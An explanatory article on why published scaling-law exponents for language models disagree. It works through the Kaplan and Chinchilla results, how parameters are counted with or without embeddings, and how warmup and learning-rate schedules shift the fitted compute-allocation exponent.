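# Why published neural scaling exponents keep being revised, and what that means for AI forecasts

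## What is a scaling exponent, and which published values disagree?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many small and medium-sized networks and fitting a curve to the results. AI developers use the curve to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat, and forecasters use it to estimate how well future systems will perform.

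Two studies shaped research on how language models scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, advised developers to put most of any additional computation into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022), from DeepMind, advised them to grow the model and its training data at the same rate. The DeepMind team followed that advice to build a model called Chinchilla, and people now use the name for the study and its scaling law too.

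Each piece of advice depends on an exponent, and published estimates of it for text models range from 0.88 down to 0.45. Part of that range comes from disagreement about a single quantity, and the rest comes from researchers using "exponent" for several quantities. Telling the cases apart requires some definitions.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average of −ln p over held-out text, which the model did not see in training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers measure loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, about 14 percent, on the correct token, and a loss of 1.7 nats corresponds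 to about 18 percent. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because human writing is partly unpredictable.

Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training consists of adjusting them. Training tokens (D) are the tokens the model processes along the way. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes. For each token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token, and so

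C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs at six FLOPs per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this approximation against an operation-by-operation count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10 percent.

A developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the model's size must therefore halve the tokens. The compute-optimal choice is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss for the budget, often expressed as a ratio of tokens to parameters. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, had fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20.

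### Why a power law is a straight line

A power law has the form y = k·x^p, where k is a constant and p is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k + p·log x, so a plot with logarithmic axes shows a straight line with slope p. A researcher can read the exponent from the slope and extend the line with a ruler.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss L falls with the number of parameters N as L ∝ N^−0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, at every size. Halving the loss through model size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

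If the loss approaches a floor E as compute grows, the plot of log L bends near the floor, and only the plot of log(L − E) stays straight. Anyone who fits a line to the reducible loss, L − E, therefore has to estimate E as well.

### From the loss formula to the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula with exactly such a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

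The best model size for a given budget follows by ordinary calculus, which Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, write out. Since C = 6ND, D equals C/(6N). Substituting that into the formula leaves N as the only choice:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the model-size penalty shrinks and the data penalty rises, because a larger model leaves fewer tokens in the budget. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

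−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N^(α+1) and rearranging gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β

and taking the root gives the optimal size:

N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

Every factor before the last is constant, so N* ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α+β) is the allocation exponent. The optimal number of tokens accounts for the rest of the compute, so it grows as C^(1−a).

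To see how fast the loss falls along this optimal path, put N* back into the model-size penalty. It shrinks as C raised to −α·β/(α+β). The data penalty shrinks as C raised to −β·α/(α+β), which is the same power, so their sum obeys it too:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The Chinchilla constants give a = 0.46 and γ = 0.155, so ten times the compute, divided well between model size and training data, removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss.

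A larger β means that the loss falls faster with data, but it also raises a, the share of new compute that should go to parameters. This is because a data penalty that shrinks quickly needs fewer extra tokens to keep it small. At the optimum, the ratio of tokens to parameters scales as C^(1−2a). The ratio stays constant when a = 0.5, falls as compute budgets grow when a is above 0.5, and rises when a is below 0.5.

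### How Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted the loss with power laws that had no floor. The loss fell as N^−0.076 when only model size N limited it, as D^−0.095 when only dataset size D did, and as C^−0.057 for the best results at each amount of compute C.

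They had trained nearly all of these models with the same batch size, which is the number of tokens processed before each adjustment of the parameters. They knew that this wasted compute, so they also estimated how much each run would have needed with much smaller batches. After this adjustment, the loss exponent was 0.050 and the allocation exponent was 0.73. Without it, the optimal model size in their plot grows with an exponent of 0.88, the value that *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) later set out to reproduce. With an allocation exponent of 0.73, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

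### How Hoffmann and colleagues located the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million. The researchers estimated the optimum in three ways.

The most direct method was to fix a set of model sizes and vary the number of training tokens. They trained each size, up to about 10 billion parameters, on four token counts spanning a factor of 16, and smoothed the resulting loss curves. Then, at 1,500 levels of compute, they found which model had the lowest loss. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those models' sizes and of compute gave a = 0.50.

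An IsoFLOP curve instead holds the compute fixed. The team chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and at each one trained models of many sizes, setting the number of tokens so that every run used the whole budget. Loss plotted against model size then forms a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones have seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as N* for that budget, and fitted a line through the nine low points on logarithmic axes, which gave a = 0.49. The method requires only fitting parabolas and lines, and it has become popular. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have used it.

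For the parametric fit, the DeepMind team pooled the final losses from both sets of experiments and found the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit them, using an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs. They then calculated the allocation exponent from α and β and reported 0.46, with a range of 0.454 to 0.455 from repeated fits to random subsets of the runs. Secondary accounts that give 0.454 use the lower end of that range.

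The difference between exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 has little effect over the range of the experiments, but the effect grows with scale. For a compute-optimal model of 67 billion parameters, the fixed-size estimate gives 1.5 trillion tokens and the parametric fit gives 4.1 trillion. At a trillion parameters, they give 21 trillion and 94 trillion. The common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the fixed-size and IsoFLOP estimates, not from the parametric fit.

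The team also trained two models at 10^21 FLOPs to compare its advice with that of Kaplan and colleagues. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the team's own optimum, reached a lower loss than the one with about 4.7 billion, close to the optimum implied by Kaplan and colleagues. Chinchilla then outperformed Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and a quarter of the training data, on nearly every benchmark the team tried. These tests are good evidence against 0.73 as a guide for models of that size. They don't show whether 0.46 or 0.50 is more accurate, because the estimates for Gopher's budget ran from 40 to 70 billion parameters and the team trained a model only at the largest size.

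### Published values, 2020 to 2026

Later estimates are hard to compare. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 fitted a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result.

The table gives estimates for text models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the parametric formula to a partial reconstruction of the DeepMind runs, and Czech and colleagues refitted it to 217 of the runs, all below 10^21 FLOPs. The values for DeepSeek's and Meta's models are also as reported by Czech and colleagues. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas to each of two newer sets of runs, a 2025 collection called Farseer and the paper's own SK-Grid. The first is the Chinchilla formula, which adds the model-size and data penalties, and the second is a "coupled" version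 that raises their sum to a power k before adding the floor. This does not move the minimum, so a = β/(α+β) still holds, but it multiplies γ by k. Where a study published α and β but not a or γ, the missing values are calculated from its published constants.

| Year | Source | Runs and model sizes | Method | a | Loss exponent against compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues | 768 to 1.5B parameters, embeddings excluded | Best model at each compute level, fixed batch | 0.88 | 0.057 (total loss) |
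| 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues | Same runs | Same, adjusted for batch size | 0.73 | 0.050 (total loss) |
| 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 70M to about 10B | Fixed sizes, varying tokens | 0.50 | – |
| 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues | Up to 16B, nine budgets | IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | – |
| 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues | Both sets of runs | Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.155 |
| 2024 | DeepSeek | Three text datasets | IsoFLOP curves | 0.45, 0.52, 0.58 | – |
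| 2024 | Besiroglu and colleagues | DeepMind runs, partly reconstructed | Parametric fit | 0.51 | 0.178 |
| 2024 | Porian and colleagues | 16 sizes, 5M to 901M | IsoFLOP curves, final set-up | 0.50, 0.52 | – |
| 2024 | Meta (Llama 3) | Llama 3 test runs | IsoFLOP curves | 0.46 | – |
| 2026 | Czech and colleagues | 217 DeepMind runs | Parametric fit | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 2026 | Videau and colleagues | Farseer, 404 runs, 100M to 6.4B | Parametric fit; coupled fit | 0.47; 0.55 | 0.13; 0.07 |
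| 2026 | Videau and colleagues | SK-Grid, 134 runs, 134M to 4.9B | Parametric fit; coupled fit | 0.48; 0.46 | 0.16; 0.10 |

### Which of these values disagree

The widest gap in the table is in its last column, and much of it arises because the exponents measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues measured how fast the total loss, including the floor, falls with compute, while γ describes only the reducible loss. Because the floor does not shrink, the total always falls by a smaller proportion than the reducible part, so an exponent of 0.057 for the total loss and 0.178 for the reducible loss can describe the same curve. Pearce and Song concluded that most of the difference comes from the earlier study's not separating out the floor, together with its small models and its way of counting parameters.

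The same caution applies to exponents for loss against model size or data. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents of 0.076 and 0.095 are far below the α of 0.34 and β of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, but Kaplan's exponents too describe the total loss. The two studies also define D differently. In Kaplan's law for data, D is the size of the dataset, which a model could read many times before the test loss stopped improving, while in the Chinchilla formula it is the number of tokens processed in a single partial pass through a larger collection.

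Mixing up these exponents creates puzzles such as one that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The loss falls faster with data (0.095) than with parameters (0.076), yet Kaplan and colleagues advised putting new compute into parameters. The derivation above explains part of this, since the penalty that shrinks faster needs less of the new compute. But inserting 0.076 and 0.095 into a = β/(α+β) gives 0.56, well short of their 0.73. Their advice rested on a separate formula, for loss against the number of parameter updates, whose exponent was 0.76. The team noticed that its equations conflicted, because keeping a model from memorising its data would require the dataset to grow as C^0.54, while efficient training would use only about C^0.26. They expected the laws to break down at or before the point where efficient training used too little data to prevent memorisation.

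Two values of the same exponent also don't conflict if they describe different systems. DeepSeek's 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 come from different datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.50 on general web text and 0.53 on computer code, and a 2025 study of health records in the compilation by Czech and colleagues gives 0.58. The training method can change the exponent too. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes models that gain parameters during training, such as one that starts at 5 billion and ends at 7.4 billion. Ordinary training needs 1.6 times as much compute to match them at 10^20 FLOPs, and on the fitted curves 2.7 times as much at 10^25. For the advantage to widen at that pace, γ has to be some 4 or 5 percent larger for the growing models, a difference that comes from the training method and doesn't imply that either value is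 wrong. The fit covers runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, plus one larger run that landed on the predicted curve, so the figure for 10^25 is an extrapolation.

The disagreement between 0.73 and 0.50 is different because it concerns what a developer should build. The two studies defined N and C slightly differently, since only one counted embeddings, but they gave incompatible advice for the same budget, and the head-to-head runs favoured the smaller model. Porian and colleagues got both answers from a single text collection and the same 16 model sizes. When they imitated the earlier study's set-up, they found a = 0.835, and the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters ran from 8 to 1,536 across their range of budgets. After changing the set-up, they found 0.497, and the ratio stayed between 14 and 16. Their 0.835 reproduces the unadjusted 0.88. The 0.73 comes from the same 2020 runs after the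 batch-size adjustment, so 0.88 and 0.73 assume different training conditions.

Published exponents disagree even when they come from the same training runs and the same formula. Parametric fits to the DeepMind runs have given 0.46, 0.51 and about 0.56, though the refits used partial versions of the data. Because these values fall on both sides of 0.5, they disagree about whether the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls as compute grows. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the original fit has the ratio rising by about 80 percent, while the fit by Czech and colleagues has it falling by about 60 percent.

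The newer runs show a similar disagreement, this time between formulas. On Farseer, the additive fit by Videau and colleagues implies a nearly constant ratio, while their coupled fit implies a falling one. They also estimated the slope of the loss surface without assuming either formula, and the result corresponds to an a of about 0.57, which favours the coupled fit. On SK-Grid, however, the coupled formula gives a rising ratio. They concluded that coupling changes the best allocation at large scale, but that the direction of the change depends on the data and the architecture.

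## How does the way parameters are counted change the exponent?

Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layers when they counted a language model's parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The choice hardly matters for a model with billions of parameters. In the small models that researchers train to find scaling laws, leaving those layers out can raise the allocation exponent, which describes how the best model size grows with training compute, from about 0.5 to about 0.75 without any change to the training runs.

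### The layers at either end of the network

A transformer works on lists of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The embedding layer is a table with one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the network looks up a row for each token it reads. The output layer multiplies the network's final list by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of v tokens, each of these layers has v × d parameters, though some models use one matrix for both layers.

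The rest of the network, its body, has about 12d² parameters per layer in the standard design. Developers usually scale the width d and the depth in roughly fixed proportion, so the body grows as d³ while the embedding grows only as d.

The smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained had three layers, a width of 96 and 5.2 million parameters, not counting its separate input table. Its output layer held 93.5 percent of those parameters. In their largest model, which had 902 million parameters, the share was 8.4 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues used a smaller vocabulary, of about 32,000 tokens, and mostly much larger models. Embeddings made up about 40 percent of their smallest model, which had 44 million parameters, and about 1 percent of their largest, which had 16 billion.

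The two end layers also need different amounts of compute, because looking up a row in the input table takes almost no arithmetic, whereas the output layer performs a full matrix multiplication for every token. For C = 6ND to be accurate, N therefore has to include the output layer but can leave out the input table. Kaplan and colleagues left out both. Porian and colleagues suggest this was because Kaplan's models used one matrix for both layers, so dropping the embedding from the parameter count also dropped the output layer from the compute estimate. For the 5.2-million-parameter model, leaving out the output layer makes the estimated compute about 16 times too low.

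When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against size for models trained almost to convergence, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves if the parameter count, N, included embeddings, and on a single curve if it didn't. They wrote that leaving embeddings out "produces significantly cleaner scaling laws", and took this as a sign that the embedding matrix could be smaller without harming performance. That is a good argument about what makes a model capable, but they also used the same N in their formula for compute, and the argument has no bearing on how much compute a model needs.

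### How a curve can pass for a power law

Pearce and Song calculated what the Chinchilla law would look like to researchers who counted only the body. They began by relating the two measures of size. If N is the body and r is the ratio of width to number of layers, then N = (12/r)·d³, and so d = (rN/12)^(1/3). The embedding has v × d parameters, which gives

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3), with ω = v·(r/12)^(1/3)

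Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the model sizes listed by Hoffmann and colleagues and got ω = 47,491. When they let the power vary as well, they got 0.34, close to the predicted one-third. Their value of ω implies a width about 39 times the number of layers, and they judged a ratio of about 40 sensible for the 2020 models too.

They then put N_total into the Chinchilla formula in place of the model size:

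L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/D^β

The number of tokens is the same however parameters are counted, so the data penalty doesn't change. The compute budget changes because researchers who count only the body take it to be 6ND. The N that minimises the loss for a fixed value of 6ND no longer follows a power law. It has only a local exponent at each size, which is the slope of the curve at that point on a log-log plot.

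For very large models, the term ωN^(1/3) is negligible and the local exponent approaches the usual β/(α+β). For very small models, nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as N^(1/3), the model-size penalty falls as N^(−α/3), and the exponent approaches β/(α/3+β). With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, these limits are 0.51 and 0.76. At intermediate sizes, the exponent exceeds both limits, because each doubling of the body enlarges the whole model by a bigger factor than the last, which makes it worth spending more of the budget on size.

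The table works through their equations with the same constants.

| Body parameters (N) | Embedding share of all parameters | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million parameters, where the local exponent is within 0.04 of its limit. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, a range that covers the exponent's whole rise and fall. They also used a larger vocabulary, of 50,257 tokens, and trained an embedding for each of 1,024 text positions. These choices raise the size at which embeddings make up half of the model from about 10 million body parameters to about 21 million, so the distortion extends to larger models.

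Pearce and Song tested what a single straight line would give over that range by generating artificial training curves from the formula for 20 model sizes between 790 and 1.58 billion body parameters. They found the best model at each level of compute and fitted a power law to the results. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. Extending the 0.78 line over a thousandfold increase in compute would give a model about 6.5 times larger than the 0.51 law would from the same starting point.

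The simulation shows that one underlying law can produce both published exponents. It can't show that the law holds for tiny models, because it extends a formula fitted to models of at least 44 million parameters down to fewer than a thousand. It also leaves out differences in training, such as the difference in batch size that separates the adjusted 0.73 from the raw 0.88.

### Two exponents from the same runs

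Pearce and Song also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on text from books. Each model saw 262 or 524 million tokens, and they chose the learning rate separately for each size. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Changing the learning-rate settings while counting all parameters made less difference, giving exponents from 0.46 to 0.58. By their own formula, embeddings make up nearly 90% or more of the parameters in models this small, so the counting method should matter most at this scale.

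*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports the same gap in later experiments on two-layer transformers. With embeddings counted, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 0.94 between their exponents. Without embeddings, the exponent for model size was 0.742. Because the depth was fixed, the non-embedding parameters grew as d² instead of d³, so the embedding share shrank more slowly with size than in Pearce and Song's formula.

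*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports three exponents for one set of runs, on networks whose units communicate in pulses. Counting only the parameters in the body gave 0.75, counting those that take part in matrix multiplications gave 0.62, and counting all of them gave 0.56. All three lines fitted equally well, with an R² of about 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit), so a researcher who looked only at the fit would have had no reason to prefer one exponent or to suspect that the line was part of a curve.

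*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares six ways of counting parameters, using models with 4 to 34 million of them. The methods differ in whether they include attention costs, the embedding and the output layer. Each gave a reasonable scaling law, and the choice of method mattered little relative to other factors. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where some of the steepest local exponents are in this size range. But methods that each give a reasonable law can still give different exponents, and the result does suggest that how much the counting method matters depends on the set-up.

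### Which parameters should count?

Pearce and Song recommend reporting total parameters. They argue that embeddings do more than translate tokens into numbers, since researchers have found interpretable structure in them, including representations of space and time. Counting total parameters is also practical, because under their formula the relation stays a straight line even for small models, so small experiments give the right exponent.

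Evidence from extrapolation, however, favors leaving embeddings out. *Predictable Scale* (2025), the paper on the Farseer runs, compares a fit that counts embeddings in the model's size with one that doesn't. The two made similar predictions near the sizes used for fitting, but beyond those sizes the fit without embeddings had less than a quarter of the other's error. The paper suggests that embedding parameters may not add to a model's capacity in the way other parameters do, which agrees with what Kaplan and colleagues saw when their curves merged. DeepSeek also compared several definitions of size. According to Porian and colleagues, it found that the best predictor of loss at large scale left out the output layer but counted the computation used by attention.

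Much of this conflict comes from using N for two quantities. In the term A/N^α, N represents the model's capacity, and in C = 6ND it determines the compute needed to process each token. Embeddings seem to add little capacity, but the output layer certainly adds compute. Porian and colleagues' count, which includes the output layer and excludes the input table, gives nearly the right compute. The two formulas don't have to use the same count, so a fit could use only the model's body for capacity and the full compute per token for C.

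Until researchers settle on one way to count parameters, anyone combining published laws has to convert them to the same count first. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses Pearce and Song's relation to convert a set of 2020 laws that excluded embeddings to total parameters. The corrected exponents depend on an assumed ratio of width to depth, which the paper sets at 5 for data other than text.

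### Shifting, tilting and bending the line

The parameter counts behind the Chinchilla law don't match the model dimensions published with them. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the width, number of layers, other dimensions and number of parameters of 50 models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the number of parameters from the dimensions using the standard formula. The published figure was higher for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average. The gap ranged from 3.6 percent to 15.2 percent and was largest for a model listed at 1.27 billion parameters, which has 1.07 billion by the formula. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced 44 of the 50 published figures by counting five parameter matrices in each attention layer instead of four, but they don't say what the extra matrix might be.

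They then refitted the Chinchilla formula with each of the three sets of counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell slightly, by 1.2 tokens per parameter with the published counts and by 0.6 with the standard formula. The uncertainty is too large to say that one trend is flatter than the other.

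The exponent depends on how the error in the parameter count varies with model size, so even a discrepancy of 15 percent can have little effect on it. If the error had risen steadily from 3.6 percent for the smallest model to 15.2 percent for the largest, α would have changed by only about 2 percent, because the models span a factor of almost 370 in size.

Schaeffer and colleagues went on to distort the counts deliberately, in four ways, and refitted the law each time.

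They tried multiplying every parameter count N by a constant c, from one-thousandth to a thousand. Since (cN)^(−α) equals c^(−α)·N^(−α), the fit absorbs the factor into the constant A and leaves the exponent α unchanged. The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters changes roughly in inverse proportion to c, but it stays equally flat as compute grows.

Leaving out the compute used by attention is a real example of a nearly proportional error. Porian and colleagues found that including it raised the effective size of their models by 10 to 21 percent, with no steady trend from small to large models. The resulting exponents were similar, but the predicted best model for Chinchilla's compute budget was about 16 billion parameters larger.

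Adding a constant to every model's parameter count resembles including or excluding embeddings. The constants ranged from about −40 million to +40 million, in a collection whose smallest model had 42 million parameters. As the constant increased, the fitted α rose steadily from 0.199 to 0.481, while β showed no trend. With β held at the refitted value of 0.366, those two values of α give allocation exponents of 0.65 and 0.43. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by almost 90 percent under the first exponent and rises to about two and a half times its starting value under the second.

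The slope explains why. If a researcher records N + c instead of N, the slope of log(N + c) against log N is

N/(N + c)

With c = 40 million, the slope is about 0.5 for a model of 42 million parameters and almost exactly 1 for one of 16 billion. The small models bunch together on the horizontal axis while their losses stay as far apart as before, so the loss seems to fall more steeply with size and the fitted α is too large. A negative constant spreads the small models out and makes α too small. Leaving out the embeddings subtracts parameters from every model, so it lowers α and raises a = β/(α+β). The 2020 exponent was also too high.

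If a counting method distorts parameter counts by a power of model size, small models appear larger than they are and large ones smaller, or the reverse. The distortion multiplies every distance on the logarithmic size axis by a factor s, so the fitted line stays straight but its slope changes, and the fitted exponent is α/s instead of α. Unlike the error from an added constant, this error doesn't fade as models grow. Over a narrow range of sizes the two errors can look the same, and a researcher can only tell them apart by training larger models.

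Adding random noise to each parameter count mostly widened the uncertainty. It also lowered α slightly, as random errors on the horizontal axis generally flatten a fitted slope. At the highest noise level, the data barely constrained A and α.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla results hold up despite sizable errors. Their conclusion holds for the errors they found in the published counts, which are close to proportional. The second and third tests support it less well, because both reversed the trend in the recommended ratio. The original study avoided most of this risk by training large models. At 500 million parameters, embeddings are about a tenth of the total, and the slope is already near 1.

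Errors in counting embedding parameters shrink as models grow, so they have almost no effect on the best size of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They cause problems when someone fits a line to small models and extends it to large ones. They also don't explain the whole gap between the two studies, since counting the output layer in the larger experiments of Porian and colleagues lowered the exponent only from 0.835 to 0.706.

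## How do learning-rate schedules and optimizer settings change the exponent?

The rest of the gap that Porian and colleagues found, between about 0.70 and the Chinchilla value of 0.50, came from their training recipe, which they modelled on the 2020 study. A scaling law should describe the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach on a given number of tokens, but researchers can only measure the loss that a particular recipe reached. A recipe that suits large models better than small ones therefore changes the slope of the fitted line.

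### The settings that control training

In each training update, the network processes a batch of text and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss. The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the parameters, and the learning rate sets how large that change is. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but leaves fewer updates for the same amount of text.

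Developers rarely keep the learning rate constant. During warmup, the first part of training, they raise it from near zero because large early steps can destabilise an untrained network. During decay, later in training, they lower it, often along a cosine curve, because smaller steps let the network settle at a lower loss.

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients still move at a useful pace. The setting β2 controls how many recent updates the average of squares covers, roughly 1/(1 − β2). A β2 of 0.95 covers about 20 updates, and 0.999 about 1,000.

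### The Chinchilla authors' explanation

Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, with 3,000 updates of warmup followed by a cosine decay that would have reached zero after about 131 billion tokens. They took the loss for smaller amounts of data from partway through a run.

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that losses read partway through a long schedule understate what a model can learn from fewer than 130 billion tokens. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there. They argued that this contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than data. In their own runs, they matched the length of the cosine decay to the number of tokens and found that this gave the lowest final loss at every model size.

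Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test whether mismatched learning-rate decay changes the allocation exponent. When Porian and colleagues ran that test, mismatched decay was the only explanation they knew of in the literature for the difference between the Kaplan and Hoffmann exponents.

### One experiment, corrected step by step

Porian and colleagues analysed over 900 training runs of models in 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They drew IsoFLOP curves at 12 compute budgets, each double the last, from 1.25 × 10^16 to about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs.

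They did this on two text collections. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens and resembles the data Kaplan and colleagues used. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens of web pages and resembles about half of the DeepMind mix. They started from a close copy of the 2020 recipe and changed one thing at a time.

| Set-up | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
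| Copy of the 2020 recipe | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Add cosine decay matched to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and β2, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The second row shows the effect of parameter counting. The last row removes the decay again, so its baseline is the 0.602 in the third row. The two collections agree to within 0.03 at every step, although the team tuned the settings only on RefinedWeb.

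### Why a long warmup steepens the line

The 2020 warmup lasted 3,000 updates of 524,288 tokens each, or about 1.57 billion tokens, regardless of model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model in the Porian experiments would train on only about 100 million tokens. With a linear warmup, its learning rate would reach only about 7 percent of the planned peak by the end of training. Half of the 16 models would finish training at that ratio before the warmup ended.

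A small model that stops training during warmup has learned little, so at a small budget it is better to pick an even smaller model and train it on more tokens to get past warmup. At larger budgets, the number of tokens is already large and barely needs to rise, so nearly all the extra compute goes into model size.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 tokens per parameter is best at every compute budget with a sensible warmup. The best model then has 29 million parameters at 10^17 FLOPs and 290 million at 10^19, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes it ten times larger, and a = 0.5. Now suppose the long warmup doubles the best number of training tokens at the smaller budget, from 0.58 billion to 1.15 billion, and changes nothing at the larger one. Since C = 6ND, the best model at the smaller budget shrinks to 14 million parameters. The same increase in compute now makes the best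 model 20 times larger, and a = log 20 / log 100 = 0.65.

Porian and colleagues point out that the problem is visible in the 2020 paper, where the best number of updates for many budgets is close to or below 3,000. They fixed it by warming up for as many tokens as the model has parameters. With that rule, the best training run was always at least five times as long as the warmup, and the exponent fell from 0.706 to 0.602.

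They also checked how much the exact warmup length matters by training a 108-million-parameter model on about 2.1 billion tokens. The loss stayed between 3.528 and 3.546 for warmups of 0.25 to 8 tokens per parameter. At 16 tokens per parameter, which is about 1.7 billion tokens and close to the 2020 setting, it rose to 3.586, an increase of about 0.05 nats. At the smallest budgets, shortening the warmup lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats. Because the error from a long warmup shrinks this quickly with scale, it changes the slope of the fitted line.

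### Why decay lowers the loss but barely moves the best size

At the budgets in these experiments, the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens. On a cosine curve that lasts 131 billion tokens, the learning rate has fallen by less than 1.5 percent at that point, so the 2020 models trained with effectively no decay. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right that the schedule was badly matched to the runs.

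Porian and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each compute budget, with a cosine decay that reached 1 percent of the peak learning rate at the end of the budget. The loss fell substantially, and the benefit grew with compute. But the exponent only fell from 0.602 to 0.571, which was not enough to match Chinchilla. Their final set-up did match it, with an exponent of 0.497, using a constant learning rate and tuned settings.

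The reason is that the allocation exponent depends only on where the bottom of each IsoFLOP valley lies, and a change that lowers the whole valley equally leaves the bottom in the same place. Suppose decay reduces the loss by an amount g(C) that depends on the budget but not on the model size. The loss at a fixed budget becomes

L(N, C/(6N)) − g(C)

The second term contains no N, so its derivative with respect to N is zero and N* stays the same. The term can still change how fast the loss falls with compute, because g may grow with C. Porian and colleagues observed roughly this. The remaining shift of 0.03 suggests that the benefit of decay depends slightly on model size.

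The argument by Hoffmann and colleagues depended on the mismatch harming some runs much more than others. At these budgets, the learning rate was nearly constant in every run, so the mismatch harmed them all about equally.

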